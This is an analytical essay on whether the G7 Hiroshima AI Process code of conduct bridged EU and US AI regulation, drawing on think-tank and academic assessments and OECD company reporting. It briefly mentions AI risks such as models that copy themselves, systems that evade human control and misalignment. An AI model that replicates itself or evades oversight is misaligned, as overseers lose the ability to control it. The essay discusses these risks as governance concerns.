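# Did the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Bridge EU and US AI Governance? The Verdicts of Think Tanks and Academics

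## What the G7 agreed, and three things "bridging" can mean

The Group of Seven (G7) began the Hiroshima AI Process, its work on advanced artificial intelligence, in May 2023 under Japan's presidency. The G7 members are Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union also takes part. Within seven months the members had agreed principles and a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop the most advanced AI systems. Meanwhile, the EU was finishing a binding AI law, while the United States relied mainly on promises from companies and guidance from agencies. Analysts at think tanks and universities disagree about whether the G7 texts bridged the two approaches, partly because "bridge" can describe quite different achievements.

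### The gap in 2023

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and EU lawmakers were still negotiating the final text in autumn 2023. The draft set legal requirements, with fines for breaches, for AI systems that companies placed on the EU market, so an American developer with European customers would have to comply.

The United States had no equivalent. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Montreal research centre CEIMIA, describes a federal approach that works industry by industry through agencies. It relies on older laws about discrimination, consumer protection and product liability, and on voluntary guidance such as the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In July 2023 AI companies also made voluntary commitments at the White House, and the G7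 code built on them, according to *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct for developing advanced AI*, a statement by the AI developer Inflection AI.

The G7's own members were divided in the same way. Hiroki Habuka, a non-resident fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, described the split in his 2023 commentary *The Path to Trustworthy AI*. He wrote that the EU and Canada favoured comprehensive binding rules, while Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States favoured guidance for each sector. He also warned that both sides called their approach "risk-based" but meant different things by it. The EU sorted AI systems into four classes, from minimal to unacceptable risk, according to their purpose and who used them. Under NIST's framework, an organisation estimates how severe and how probable a harm would be for each system. A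 company could complete NIST's exercise thoroughly and still not know which EU class its product belonged to. The G7 code later asked organisations to follow "a risk-based approach" without defining the term.

### From the summit to the Friends Group

The G7 leaders met in Hiroshima from 19 to 21 May 2023. In paragraph 38 of their communiqué (G7, 2023), they instructed ministers to set up the process through a working group, together with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the Global Partnership on AI, an international expert body. In the same paragraph they stressed "interoperability between AI governance frameworks", but recognised that "approaches and policy instruments" for reaching "the common vision and goal of trustworthy AI" might differ among the members.

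Habuka's commentary quotes this sentence inexactly. His quotation starts at "the common vision and goal", so the goal seems to vary among members, but the leaders had said that the goal was common and the instruments varied. He correctly interprets the sentence to mean that the G7 was not trying to harmonise its members' policies. The leaders repeated it almost unchanged in December.

On 30 October 2023, the leaders of the G7 (2023) issued a joint statement welcoming the guiding principles for organisations developing advanced AI and the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct (the G7 code). President Biden issued an executive order on AI the same day, and Digital Watch's *DW Weekly #134* (2023) called the two events a "double bill". On 1 December the digital ministers of the G7 (2023) endorsed a wider package, the Hiroshima AI Process Comprehensive Policy Framework, and the leaders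 endorsed it on 6 December.

The code dates from October and the framework from December, but secondary accounts often confuse the two dates. The European Commission's *G7 Leaders' Statement on the Hiroshima AI Process* (2023), a web page dated 30 October, lists all four parts of the framework as if they already existed. CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process* (2026), a timeline by the Center for AI and Digital Policy, gives October in one passage and December in another. According to the official texts, the leaders were still instructing ministers in October to develop the framework "by the end of this year", and the ministers introduced two of its parts as new in December.

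Japan then looked for support outside the G7. In May 2024 Kishida announced a Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group of 49 countries and regions (*Speech by Prime Minister KISHIDA Fumio at the Generative AI Side Event*). By March 2026 it had 66, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026). The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group (2026) calls itself a voluntary framework of countries "supporting the spirit" of the process, and also lists 38 companies and other organisations as partners. These numbers are evidence that the G7's stated aims have spread, but not that any government accepts another's compliance work, since joining doesn't require that. The group's plan for 2026 includes a study of how the Hiroshima process fits with members' own frameworks. Volunteers will carry it out, led by a Japanese ministry, a Singaporean agency and a preparatory school in South Korea.

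### What the framework contains

The framework has four parts:

- an OECD report on the risks and opportunities of generative AI, which the ministers had welcomed in September 2023;
- the guiding principles, in a version for developers (October) and a version for everyone who builds, supplies or uses advanced AI (December);
- the G7 code;
- joint projects with the OECD, UNESCO and others, for example a competition for ideas to counter disinformation.

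Eleven of the 12 principles are, almost word for word, the headings of the 11 actions in the code. Under each heading, the code adds a few paragraphs on what a developer might do. The twelfth principle, added in the December version, concerns digital literacy, training and sharing information about new risks. It has no matching action because the code addresses only developers.

Some of those added paragraphs are more specific than others. Action 1 of the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* covers finding and reducing risks before and after release. Developers should combine internal testing with independent external testing, using methods "such as red-teaming", in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. They should test at several points, in secure environments, and keep records. The action lists seven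 kinds of risk, including help with chemical or biological weapons, offensive hacking, and models that copy themselves. Although the list is concrete, developers need to attend to these risks only "as appropriate", and the code has no required test, pass mark or rule about who counts as independent.

Under Action 3, organizations should publish transparency reports on "all new significant releases", including the results of red-teaming. The G7 did not define "significant" or provide a template, though the OECD later added a questionnaire, the Reporting Framework. Action 7, on marking AI-generated content, is more specific about what the hidden data attached to a text or image should contain. It should identify the model or service that made the content, but need not identify the user. The whole action applies only "where technically feasible".

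The drafters deliberately kept "a certain level of abstraction" so that parties with different views could agree, according to a Government of Japan article on the process. Matsuo Yutaka, the chair of Japan's AI Strategy Council, considered it a great achievement to have included any specifics at all. That seems a fair judgement of the diplomacy, but the vagueness is a problem for companies' compliance departments, because two regulators can read "as appropriate" differently. The G7 expressly allowed for such differences by accepting in the preamble that jurisdictions "may take their own unique approaches" to carrying out the actions. Action 11 ends with a reminder to comply with applicable law, which differs between jurisdictions.

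### Shared principles, recognition, legal convergence

Two days after the leaders' statement, the law firm Cleary Gottlieb asked in the subtitle of its memo *G7 Leaders Publish AI Code of Conduct* (2023) whether the code was a "common thread in the patchwork" of national AI rules. Bridging EU and US governance can mean at least three things. *Shared principles* means both sides have stated the same aims. *Recognition* means one side accepts compliance work done for the other. *Legal convergence* means the laws themselves become more similar.

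A hypothetical case shows how much these differ. An American developer is about to release a new model. It hires outside testers, who spend weeks trying to get the model to explain how to grow a dangerous virus or break into a company's network. The developer fixes the problems they find and writes a report on the attempts, the failures and the fixes. It must then show a European regulator and an American agency that it has tested the model properly.

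If the two sides share only principles, both officials will agree that the developer was right to red-team, because the EU and the United States both endorsed a code that recommends it. The developer has some assurance that neither side will dismiss the exercise as irrelevant. It may still have to write two reports in two formats, and perhaps repeat some tests because one authority wanted different attacks or testers. Judging by their wording, the G7 texts meet this standard.

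Recognition means that the European regulator accepts the report, or a defined part of it, as evidence under EU law, and the American agency does the same for testing done to EU requirements. Both sides need a common method (which attacks, how many attempts, what counts as a failure), some reason to trust each other's testers, and a legal provision that allows the foreign document as evidence.

The presumption of conformity in EU law could supply the last of these. Under it, anyone who follows a named standard is presumed to comply with the law unless shown otherwise. Faveri and colleagues describe how the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write such standards for the AI Act. If those bodies adopted an international standard on red-teaming that American firms already followed, one round of testing could serve in both the EU and the US. The G7 code is not such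 a standard, and nothing in its text creates a presumption of conformity. Habuka wrote in 2023 that common technical standards would let countries with different rules assess each other's AI systems, but that the G7 had not addressed how standards would connect to regulation.

Legal convergence would mean that American law came to require red-teaming of roughly the same models, for roughly the same risks, as EU law does. The developer might still have to file twice, since identical laws do not oblige either authority to accept the other's paperwork. Recognition can exist even between quite different laws. Faveri and colleagues illustrate this with the shipping container. Countries have different rules about which side of the road lorries drive on and how fast they may go, but containers still cross borders because no country insists on a size that the others cannot handle.

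Of the three, recognition is closest to what specialists call regulatory interoperability, where work done to satisfy one legal system helps to satisfy another. Some authors use the term more loosely. Faveri and colleagues define it as "intentional overlap and consistency between rules" and include national policies that align with an international code of conduct. By that definition, the G7 code would promote interoperability merely by influencing national policies. The narrower sense is better for testing a claim about bridging, because a company can check whether satisfying one regulator reduces the work another requires.

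The G7's own usage fell somewhere between the two. In an action plan of 30 April 2023 on "interoperable tools for trustworthy AI", the ministers of the G7 (2023) resolved to encourage work on international technical standards. Recognition can build on such standards, but it also requires a legal step to give them effect. The G7 ruled out legal convergence as an aim, in the communiqué and again in the preamble to the code, so critics who fault the Hiroshima process because EU and US laws still differ are holding it to a target that its members declined to set. Whether the process brought recognition any closer is a more open question.

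### A bridge in time

European officials also used "bridge" to mean a stopgap before regulation. *G7 to agree AI code of conduct for companies* (Foo, 2023), a Reuters story from the day before the leaders released the code, paraphrased Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the European Commission, as saying that the code would act as a bridge until regulation was in place. The regulation she had in mind was the AI Act. Jourová had made the remark earlier that month in Kyoto, where she had gone to attend a United Nations forum on internet governance and launch a consultation on the code (*Vice-President Jourová in Japan to attend the 18th Internet Governance Forum*, EU Reporter, 2023).

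Her colleague Margrethe Vestager had made the same case since the spring. At a meeting of the EU-US Trade and Technology Council in Sweden on 31 May 2023, she called for a voluntary code within months as a safeguard while lawmakers worked on legislation (Blenkinsop, *EU tech chief calls for voluntary AI code of conduct within months*). She warned that even in the best case, the AI Act would have no effect for two or three years (Science|Business, *EU and US hatch transatlantic plan to rein in ChatGPT*). There is a trace of this thinking in the preamble to the G7 code, where the G7 asks organisations to follow the actions "while governments develop" more lasting rules.

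The two meanings are easy to merge. In a single sentence in June 2023, the newsletter Digital Watch described the planned code both as an attempt to bridge the American and European approaches and as an intermediate step before US companies had to obey EU rules. In October, the European Commission took yet another view in *Commission Welcomes G7 Leaders' Agreement on Guiding Principles and a Code of Conduct* (2023). It expected the code to "complement" the AI Act internationally, which implies that the code would still matter once the Act applied.

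The code could succeed as the temporary bridge Jourová described if it led developers to test their models more carefully until regulation arrived, even if no European regulator ever accepted an American test report. Her remark is therefore poor evidence that the Commission expected the code to join the two systems. She also assumed that regulation was coming, which was true of the EU in October 2023 but not of the United States, where Congress was not close to passing a comparable law.

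## The case that the code gives both sides a common baseline

The analysts most favorable to the G7 code argue that it gave the EU and the US a common text on which legislators, courts and companies could build. They do not claim that it unified European and American law. Hiroki Habuka did the most to develop this argument, first alone and then with David Socol de la Osa, a legal scholar at Hitotsubashi University in Tokyo. Two other CSIS researchers and four authors writing for the Brookings Institution in Washington made related arguments.

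### A forecast from before the code

Habuka wrote his 2023 commentary for CSIS after the Hiroshima summit but before the G7 released the code, so it is a forecast. He placed his hopes in common technical standards rather than harmonised laws, but warned that standards would not solve every problem. Fairness and explainability depend partly on who uses a system and whom it affects, so developers cannot establish them by measurement alone.

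He also predicted in passing that countries could use frameworks from bodies such as the OECD as benchmarks when they wrote regulation or decided who should pay for harm. Still, he concluded that it was "not entirely clear" what cooperation would add to existing national policies and international partnerships. In his later work with Socol de la Osa, he tries to answer that question.

### The argument and its premises

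Habuka and Socol de la Osa first made this argument in *Shaping Global AI Governance* (2024), a CSIS report funded by Microsoft. They revised it for a Cambridge University Press journal as *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* (2025). They declare no funding for the article but note that it updates the report. Microsoft sells AI in both the EU and the US and would gain from not having to comply with two sets of rules, which is a reason to check the argument but not to dismiss it.

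The argument has three premises:

1. The G7 members' own policies already cover most of the same subjects as the code.
2. A text without legal force can still change what companies do. They may follow it as good practice or to prepare for regulation, write it into contracts, or find that a court takes it into account when deciding liability.
3. The G7 members were writing or revising AI rules, and could bring the code into them by citing it, matching its content or formally adopting it.

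If all three hold, the members' rules should come to fit together because they draw on the same source.

The second premise matters most for the United States, where lawsuits settle some questions that regulators settle in Europe. Suppose an AI system gives dangerous advice and an injured customer sues the developer for negligence. The court must decide what a careful developer would have done. The customer's lawyer could point out that seven governments had endorsed a code that recommends red-teaming, and that this developer had done none. This is plausible, but Habuka and Socol de la Osa cite general scholarship on soft law to support it, and no contract or judgment in which the code played a part. They also became more cautious. In 2024 they wrote that the code's "gravitas and direction" wield practical influence, but in 2025 they wrote only that such documents "can" do so.

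They support the first premise with a table at the end of the article. Beside each of the code's 11 actions, they list matching passages from the AI Act for the EU and from the White House commitments of July 2023 for the United States. They find an EU match for every action and a US match for all but Action 11, which covers data quality, personal data and intellectual property. In the abstract, they call the result "a high degree of interoperability".

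Some of the matches are close. Action 1 and the first White House commitment both concern red-teaming, and Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose AI models to carry out and document adversarial testing. Other matches are loose. Action 7 is about identifying AI-generated content, yet its EU entries include Article 48, on CE marking. Manufacturers use the CE mark to show that a product meets EU rules, not to identify AI-generated content. Action 8 encourages developers to invest in safety research, but its EU entries include the Act's statement of purpose and list of banned practices, neither of which requires anyone to fund research.

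Even a solid match shows only that two texts deal with the same subject. Many of the EU articles in the table apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, not to general-purpose AI models as such. The paper itself lists what the Act adds to the code, including assessments before sale, registration, outright bans and a summary of the content used for training, so a developer could follow all 11 of the code's actions and still break EU law.

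### Counting the overlap

Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *Foundation Model Transparency Reports*, provide a way to measure the distance between shared subjects and equal duties, at least for transparency. They started from 100 items of information that a developer could disclose about a model, from the size of its training data to the way users can appeal against a penalty. For each of six government policies, one reader then marked the items that the policy covered. The results for three of them were:

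| Policy | Resources used to build the model | The model itself | Release and use | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | 0 | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| G7 code | 0 | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| EU AI Act | 9 | 13 | 8 | 30 |

All seven White House items are also in the G7 code, and ten of the code's 12 are in the AI Act. An American company that kept only its White House promises would cover six of the Act's 30 items, while one that followed the G7 code would cover ten. The four extra items are a description of the company's safety measures, notice to users that they are dealing with an AI system, and two kinds of documentation for businesses that build on the model.

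The code extended the common ground, but not very far. Twenty EU items lie outside it, including all nine on the resources used to build a model, such as training data, computing power and energy. Developers who follow the code publish their information for everyone, but the Act also requires them to give some of it to regulators and to firms that use their models.

These numbers are approximate, and no second reader checked the judgement calls behind them. They cover only disclosure, so they don't measure how closely the texts agree on testing or security. The researchers worked from the compromise text of the Act that the Council of the EU circulated in January 2024, which differs from the final law mainly in numbering and wording. They saw a practical benefit in the overlap, since a developer could prepare one standard report and reuse parts of it in several jurisdictions. That would be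 a modest form of regulatory interoperability, even if no regulator formally accepted another's paperwork.

The G7 code contains everything in the White House list because the G7 built on that list. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) describe the sequence in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, a commentary for Brookings. After Japan launched the Hiroshima process, officials in the EU-US Trade and Technology Council agreed to develop a proposed code. The White House then obtained voluntary commitments from leading developers, and the G7 used these as the basis for its principles and code. The OECD later developed a way for companies to report on how they apply the code. On this account, the common baseline began largely as commitments made to the White House, which the other G7 members accepted and expanded, although European officials had helped to start the work.

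### What became of the routes into law

The third premise was a prediction, so it can be checked against later events. Habuka and Socol de la Osa identified a way the code could enter national rules in each of Canada, the EU, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States.

In Canada the opening was the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, a bill that died in January 2025 when the government prorogued Parliament. In the United States the authors pointed to President Biden's executive order and more than 105 draft AI bills, over 35 of them about reducing risk. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and any bills Congress had not passed lapsed when its term ended that month. In the United Kingdom they thought ministers could draw on the code when updating guidance for developers of the most advanced models, and perhaps in later regulation. The government that took office in July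 2024 promised a law on such models but had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025.

Japan went furthest. Its ministries built the Hiroshima principles directly into their AI Guidelines for Business in April 2024, which is why the Japanese column of the authors' table repeats the code's headings. Japan's legislation turned out milder than the authors had expected. They had discussed a ruling-party proposal that would have required developers of powerful models to take seven measures, including outside checks for vulnerabilities. The law that the Diet passed in May 2025 sets no penalties for companies, but it requires the government to draw up guidelines in keeping with international norms. This is an example of the process the authors described, but it does little to narrow the gap between the EU and the United States, because Japan had favoured guidance over binding rules from the start.

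The EU looked more promising because Article 56 of the AI Act requires the Commission's AI Office to encourage codes of practice for general-purpose AI models, "taking into account international approaches". Habuka and Socol de la Osa read this as giving international standards a role, and so as an opportunity to cite the G7 code or use its content. But the drafters of an EU code could take the G7 code into account and still write something different.

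### A presumption of conformity

In *Advancing the Hiroshima AI Process Code of Conduct*, a CSIS paper from March 2024, Gregory Allen and Georgia Adamson proposed that the G7, then under Italy's presidency, make its code detailed enough to meet EU requirements. A company that could show it followed the improved code would then have a presumption of conformity in the EU. The Japanese government funded the paper, and Allen and Adamson make some of their recommendations in CSIS's name.

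Their plan was more ambitious than the general case for a baseline because it aimed at recognition. In the red-teaming example, the American developer could have tested its model once, under the G7 code, and used the results in Brussels. They also thought the attempt would be worthwhile even if the Commission rejected the result, because they considered the 11 actions too vague for developers to apply.

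Members of the European Parliament who had helped draft the AI Act told Allen and Adamson that the G7 code had directly inspired parts of it, including the provision on codes of practice. They also considered the G7 code the best available starting point for the EU's own code. Some influence is possible, because the G7 released its code at the end of October 2023 and EU negotiators reached their deal on the Act in early December. But Allen and Adamson do not name the legislators or identify any borrowed wording, and two groups writing about the same models in the same months would probably have covered many of the same subjects anyway.

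The paper places the provision in Article 52, a number from an earlier draft. In the final Act, the rule for identifying the most capable models is in Article 51, providers' duties are in Articles 53 and 55, and codes of practice are in Article 56.

More seriously, the plan conflated two instruments with different legal effects. Under Articles 53 and 55, a provider gains a presumption of conformity by following a harmonised standard, such as those written by CEN and CENELEC. A provider that follows a code of practice may rely on it to demonstrate compliance until such a standard exists, but does not gain the presumption. A provider that follows neither must convince the Commission that it complies by other adequate means.

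If the EU had adopted an improved G7 code as its code of practice, companies would have had an accepted way of showing that they complied with the AI Act. For companies to get a presumption of conformity, CEN and CENELEC would have had to turn the text into a technical standard and replace "as appropriate" with much more exact wording.

Neither happened. Allen and Adamson had expected the EU to need a draft by February 2025, which left the G7 about 11 months. The final Act set a deadline of 2 May, and the Commission published the EU code of practice on 10 July 2025. Independent experts led the drafting, and hundreds of companies, researchers and civil society groups took part. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last applies only to providers of the most capable models. During 2024 the G7 had worked on the OECD Reporting Framework, which gives companies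 a way to describe what they do but does not set out their duties more exactly. A company that follows only the G7 code therefore has no special standing under the AI Act, although it can offer its work as evidence.

By August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had signed the EU code of practice. They were five of the seven companies that had made the first White House commitments two years earlier. Meta refused to sign, and Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Leading American developers and a European regulator ended up working from a common document, but it came from EU law, not the G7. The companies' wish to keep selling in the EU would be enough to explain the signatures, though defenders of the G7 code could argue that the companies signed more readily because they had already made similar promises elsewhere, and that may be true.

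### The G7 as one forum among many

Kerry and colleagues see the G7 code as a stage in a longer process, and it might also have been useful in that way. They discuss the Hiroshima process only briefly. They mainly ask whether the world needs a central authority for AI, perhaps modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and conclude that many linked forums work better.

They describe the G7 as an "incubator". Japan proposed a study of AI to the G7's digital ministers in 2016, the OECD took over the work and adopted its AI principles in 2019, and the G20 then drew on those principles. The Hiroshima process followed a similar path. A few wealthy, like-minded countries can agree quickly, and they have legal authority over most of the leading developers. Larger organisations can then develop the text and bring in more countries. If one forum stalls, the others carry on, and where they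 duplicate each other's work, governments can compare the results. The Friends Group kept growing after American policy changed in 2025, which is the kind of resilience the authors had in mind.

They compare this arrangement to the internet, which also has no central government. The comparison has a weakness when applied to recognition. Independent networks can exchange data because they all use the same technical protocols. Governments can pass a list of principles from the G7 to the OECD without anything so exact, but a European regulator needs an agreed method of testing to accept an American test report.

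Kerry and colleagues acknowledge that governing AI raises broader policy questions than running the internet does, and they look to technical standards for much of the common method. At the time of their commentary, a joint committee of the international standards organisations ISO and IEC had members from 59 countries, had published 21 AI standards and was working on eight more. Their case is close to Habuka's 2023 forecast that G7 governments can agree on what developers should do, but standards bodies will have to work out how to check that they do it.

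## Criticism that the code is voluntary, vague and unchecked

Critics of the G7 code complain, often in the same sentence, that it is voluntary, that its wording is too general to follow, and that nobody checks what companies say about it. These complaints need different remedies. If a parliament made the code compulsory but left "as appropriate" in the text, courts would have to work out what it required. The G7 could write an exact procedure for red-teaming and still leave it optional. Audits would help only if the wording were more precise, because auditors need a definite standard for judging a company's conduct.

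### Wording that supporters also find too general

Hardly anyone disputes that the code is vague. Allen and Adamson wanted a more detailed one, and Habuka and Socol de la Osa, its main academic defenders, also concede that it lacks specificity. They propose shared definitions, common categories of risk, standard reports, audits and a means of redress. Only the definitions and risk categories would fix the wording. Standard reports and audits would address the lack of checking, and redress usually needs a court or regulator behind it, so Habuka and Socol de la Osa partly accept all three complaints.

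Shared definitions matter because companies disagree about basic terms. Researchers interviewed 11 of the first 19 organisations to report on how they apply the code, and found that the organisations used words such as "safety" and "robustness" differently, according to *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, an article about the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) on the OECD's AI policy site. One developer might call a model robust because it resists deliberate attacks, and another because it gives steady answers to ordinary users. A regulator who read both reports would then learn little about which model was safer.

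The White House commitments had the same weakness. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, wanted to grade companies on eight commitments, but had to break them into 30 yes-or-no indicators first because the text gave no way to decide whether a company had kept them. They recommend that future commitments state a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had reached it.

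To include an exact test in the G7 code, its drafters would have had to choose a method before either the EU or the United States had settled on one. That is a better reason for omitting a test in 2023 than for leaving the text unchanged afterwards.

### Whether the code needs legal force

Csernatoni (2024), in *The AI Governance Arms Race*, an article for Carnegie Europe, argued that non-binding norms let companies pick which guidelines to follow. She thought AI summits too often ended in symbolic declarations, and wanted them to lead to binding international agreements. She was criticising voluntary initiatives in general, and did not assess the G7 code or ask whether it connected EU and US rules. She named the code only in a list of examples, beside the White House commitments and a Canadian code, and mentioned the G7 leaders' statement in passing. Her phrase "good intentions without teeth"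 described UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and "many other initiatives", among which readers may reasonably count the G7 code.

Csernatoni also grants that voluntary commitments are useful while a technology is new, and she is not very hopeful about the binding alternative. The Council of Europe's convention on AI is a binding treaty, but she notes that critics could call it a set of minimum standards and that it lacks a strong system for reporting and enforcement.

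The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), which belongs to the Friends Group's community of partners, supports the Hiroshima process but also criticises it. In a statement to G7 leaders in June 2025, its president Merve Hickok and founder Marc Rotenberg called the process "critical progress" and welcomed the first company reports. But they said voluntary commitments would not give the legal clarity needed to protect human rights, and urged the leaders to turn the principles into enforceable law. CAIDP also asked the G7 to ratify the Council of Europe convention, prohibit AI systems that violate human rights, and require the termination of systems that evade human control.

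A third argument for enforcement came from Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, after company leaders proposed a standards body at the G7's Évian summit in June 2026. His Brookings commentary, *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026), doesn't mention the Hiroshima code. It argues that without enforcement comparable to that in finance, the result for AI would be "only a suggestion, not a standard". The G7 set up the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to write standards against money laundering, and countries that ignored them risked blacklisting. After the 2008 financial crisis, national regulators enforced the Basel III rules on how much capital banks must hold.

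Wheeler writes that after 2008 the G7 founded the Basel Committee, which wrote those banking rules. The central bank governors of a larger group, the G10, actually created it in 1974. The error matters little, but the way the committee works complicates his argument. It has no legal power over any bank. It agrees on standards, and national regulators then write them into their own rules and enforce them. Basel III is therefore soft law that became hard because the main countries already had bank regulators ready to adopt it, which is close to what Habuka and Socol de la Osa hoped would happen to the G7 code. The EU now has a regulator for general-purpose AI models, the Commission's AI Office. The United States had no equivalent when the G7 wrote the code, so nobody there could turn it into binding rules as bank regulators did with Basel III.

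### How the Reporting Framework works

The G7 tried to address the complaint that the code is unchecked. In March 2024 its ministers, meeting in Trento under Italy's presidency, called for tools to monitor how organisations apply the code, and the OECD developed the Reporting Framework in response. Seventeen organisations advised on it, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to the OECD's *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process*. The OECD tested a draft between July and September 2024. The UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024) lists the 20 organisations from 10 countries that took part, none of which came from France or Italy. The finished framework opened in February 2025.

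The rules appear in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, and reporting goes roughly like this:

1. An organisation confirms that it is eligible. It must be based in an OECD country, a member country of the Global Partnership on AI, or another country that adheres to the OECD's recommendation on AI. Organisations that only use AI may report too.
2. It answers every question. The original version had 39, mostly open-ended, on risk assessment, security, transparency, internal governance, marking AI-generated content, safety research and wider social benefits.
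3. It attests that the answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge.
4. OECD staff check that the organisation is eligible, that it has left no question blank and that its links open. They do not assess the substance of the answers.
5. The OECD publishes the report in full under the organisation's name and lists the organisation under the "HAIP Brand". The organisation must report again within 12 months.

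The American developer in the earlier example could write that outside testers had attacked its model before release and that it had fixed what they found. The OECD would not verify who the testers were or whether the fixes worked. The developer also could not use the report to satisfy a European regulator. The OECD warns that participation "does not constitute compliance with, or equivalence to, other frameworks", and that a listing under the brand does not certify compliance even with the G7 code. The Reporting Framework therefore lets a company publicly declare its support for the shared principles, but it does not provide recognition.

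### What companies have reported

The OECD published the first reports in spring 2025. The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* counts 19, while CAIDP counts 17 because its list omits the Romanian firm MGOIT and West Lake, an American research and education service. By the end of November 2026 the OECD's list had 60 reports, 25 from 2025 and 35 from 2026. They came from about 44 organisations, some of which had reported twice. The organisations ranged from Anthropic and OpenAI to RATP, which runs the Paris metro, and a preparatory school in South Korea.

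Of the 25 organisations that reported in 2025, 16 had reported again, assuming an unnamed American entry is Google's. Amazon and SoftBank were among the nine that had not. Neither Meta, which had advised on the framework's design, nor xAI had a report under its own name in either year.

The OECD's first analysis, *How are AI developers managing risks?*, covered 20 reports. The OECD (2025) said in its announcement that many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks, including adversarial testing and AI tools that help explain how models behave. The analysis relied on the companies' own accounts, so this finding reflects what they say they do. Several participants also told the OECD that preparing a report had improved communication between their technical, legal and executive teams. Companies are well placed to know this, and it would be a benefit even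 if no outsider read the reports.

Outsiders who did read the reports were less satisfied. Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), researchers from Brookings and the Center for Democracy & Technology, reviewed the first 24 reports, surveyed 110 people and interviewed others for *The HAIP Reporting Framework*. They found most answers "high-level and difficult to verify". Companies described red-teaming programmes but rarely gave error rates or test scores, and most did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned to do. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen described company-wide practice, one concentrated on specific models, and ten mixed the two, so readers could seldom compare them directly.

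Bogen and colleagues traced some of this to the questions. Many took the form "Does your organization do X?", which a company can answer truthfully without saying how. They also found that some of the best-known model developers, which had the staff to answer in detail, gave less specific answers than smaller firms and linked to their own policy documents instead. Bogen and colleagues are not hostile to the process. Kerry and Meltzer had earlier praised the G7 as an incubator for AI policy. Brookings receives donations from Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and Meltzer had joined Amazon's cloud business by the time the study appeared. If those connections had any influence, they presumably made the verdict kinder.

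The OECD (2026) launched version 2.0 on 28 May. It has separate questions for model developers, application developers and organisations that deploy AI, and new ones on AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence. According to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*, several questions now combine tick boxes with space for an explanation. Analysts can therefore count how many companies report a practice. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI* gives such counts. Of 31 organisations that reported between June and September 2026, 26 built or deployed agents. Twenty of those reported specific practices for identifying the risks of agents, but only eight described assessing the whole system, including the tools and data that an agent could reach. Analysts could not easily have extracted these figures from the essays of 2025.

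Fewer organisations have reported than promised to at the launch. The OECD named 55 that had pledged to report under version 2.0, and 20 of them appeared on its list with a 2026 report by the end of November. Amazon and Mistral AI had pledged but did not appear. More reports may arrive before 15 January 2027, the cut-off for the next OECD analysis.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unmitigated?* that a company could still complete the new questionnaire without naming any AI risk it faces or saying which safeguard addresses which risk. They based this conclusion on the questions alone, so it doesn't show what companies have actually left out. But their main study suggests that companies will leave risks out if allowed to. They searched the public documents of 200 of the world's largest listed companies for any acknowledgement of 24 AI risks, and 32 of the top 100 acknowledged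 none. Of the 13 general-purpose AI developers in that top 100, 85% acknowledged discrimination but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, the risk that an AI system acts against human goals. The sample excluded OpenAI and Anthropic because they were not publicly traded.

### The same badge for good and poor practice

Soon after the first reports appeared, Matthew da Mota and Christo Hall of the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, and Emily Osborne of the Canadian SHIELD Institute criticised the brand in *How Canada Can Advance International AI Governance at the G7* (2025), an opinion article for Tech Policy Press. They objected that any organisation that completes the questionnaire earns the brand, even if its safety practices are poor or its facts wrong. They knew that the OECD disclaims any endorsement, but argued that companies value the brand anyway,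 since it is one of the incentives to take part.

The critics are right about poor practice, since a company that honestly reports weak safeguards breaks no rule. They are only partly right about false statements. The OECD's current rules allow it to delist an organisation that gave information it did not believe to be accurate, or that acted inconsistently with its report. But the OECD does not check the answers, so a journalist, competitor or employee would probably have to discover the problem first.

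Da Mota and colleagues suggested to the G7 that governments could make reporting mandatory, through legislation or as a condition of public contracts and funding, or set up compatible schemes of their own. They also suggested that the G7 could create a council from different sectors to review the reports, identify the best practices and advise governments on policy.

Some evidence from another field supports the first remedy. Saeri and colleagues cite research on British listed companies, which cut their greenhouse gas emissions by about 8% relative to European peers after the UK required them to publish the figures. But emissions are measured in tonnes, so investors can compare them and auditors can check them. Requiring companies to answer open-ended questions about AI would mostly produce more documents like those of 2025. Mandatory reporting would not do much good until the council was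 set up, or at least until there were some common measures.

A council that judged reports could also drive companies away. Bogen and colleagues note that when University of Tokyo researchers suggested ranking or scoring the reports, the organisations they interviewed objected. While reporting is optional, reviewers can be only as strict as companies will tolerate, so the two remedies probably depend on each other.

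### Contracts, courts and reputation

Defenders of the code reply that soft law can work without a regulator, through contracts, courts and reputation. Bogen and colleagues think the reports could help business customers compare suppliers, and could clarify what each side of a contract should expect. They also suggest that governments and large buyers count a good report in a company's favour when awarding contracts. These are mostly recommendations and possibilities, and Bogen and colleagues give no example of a contract won or lost over a report. A company that published a false report might be sued for misleading its customers, but the claim would be harder to prove if the report was vague.

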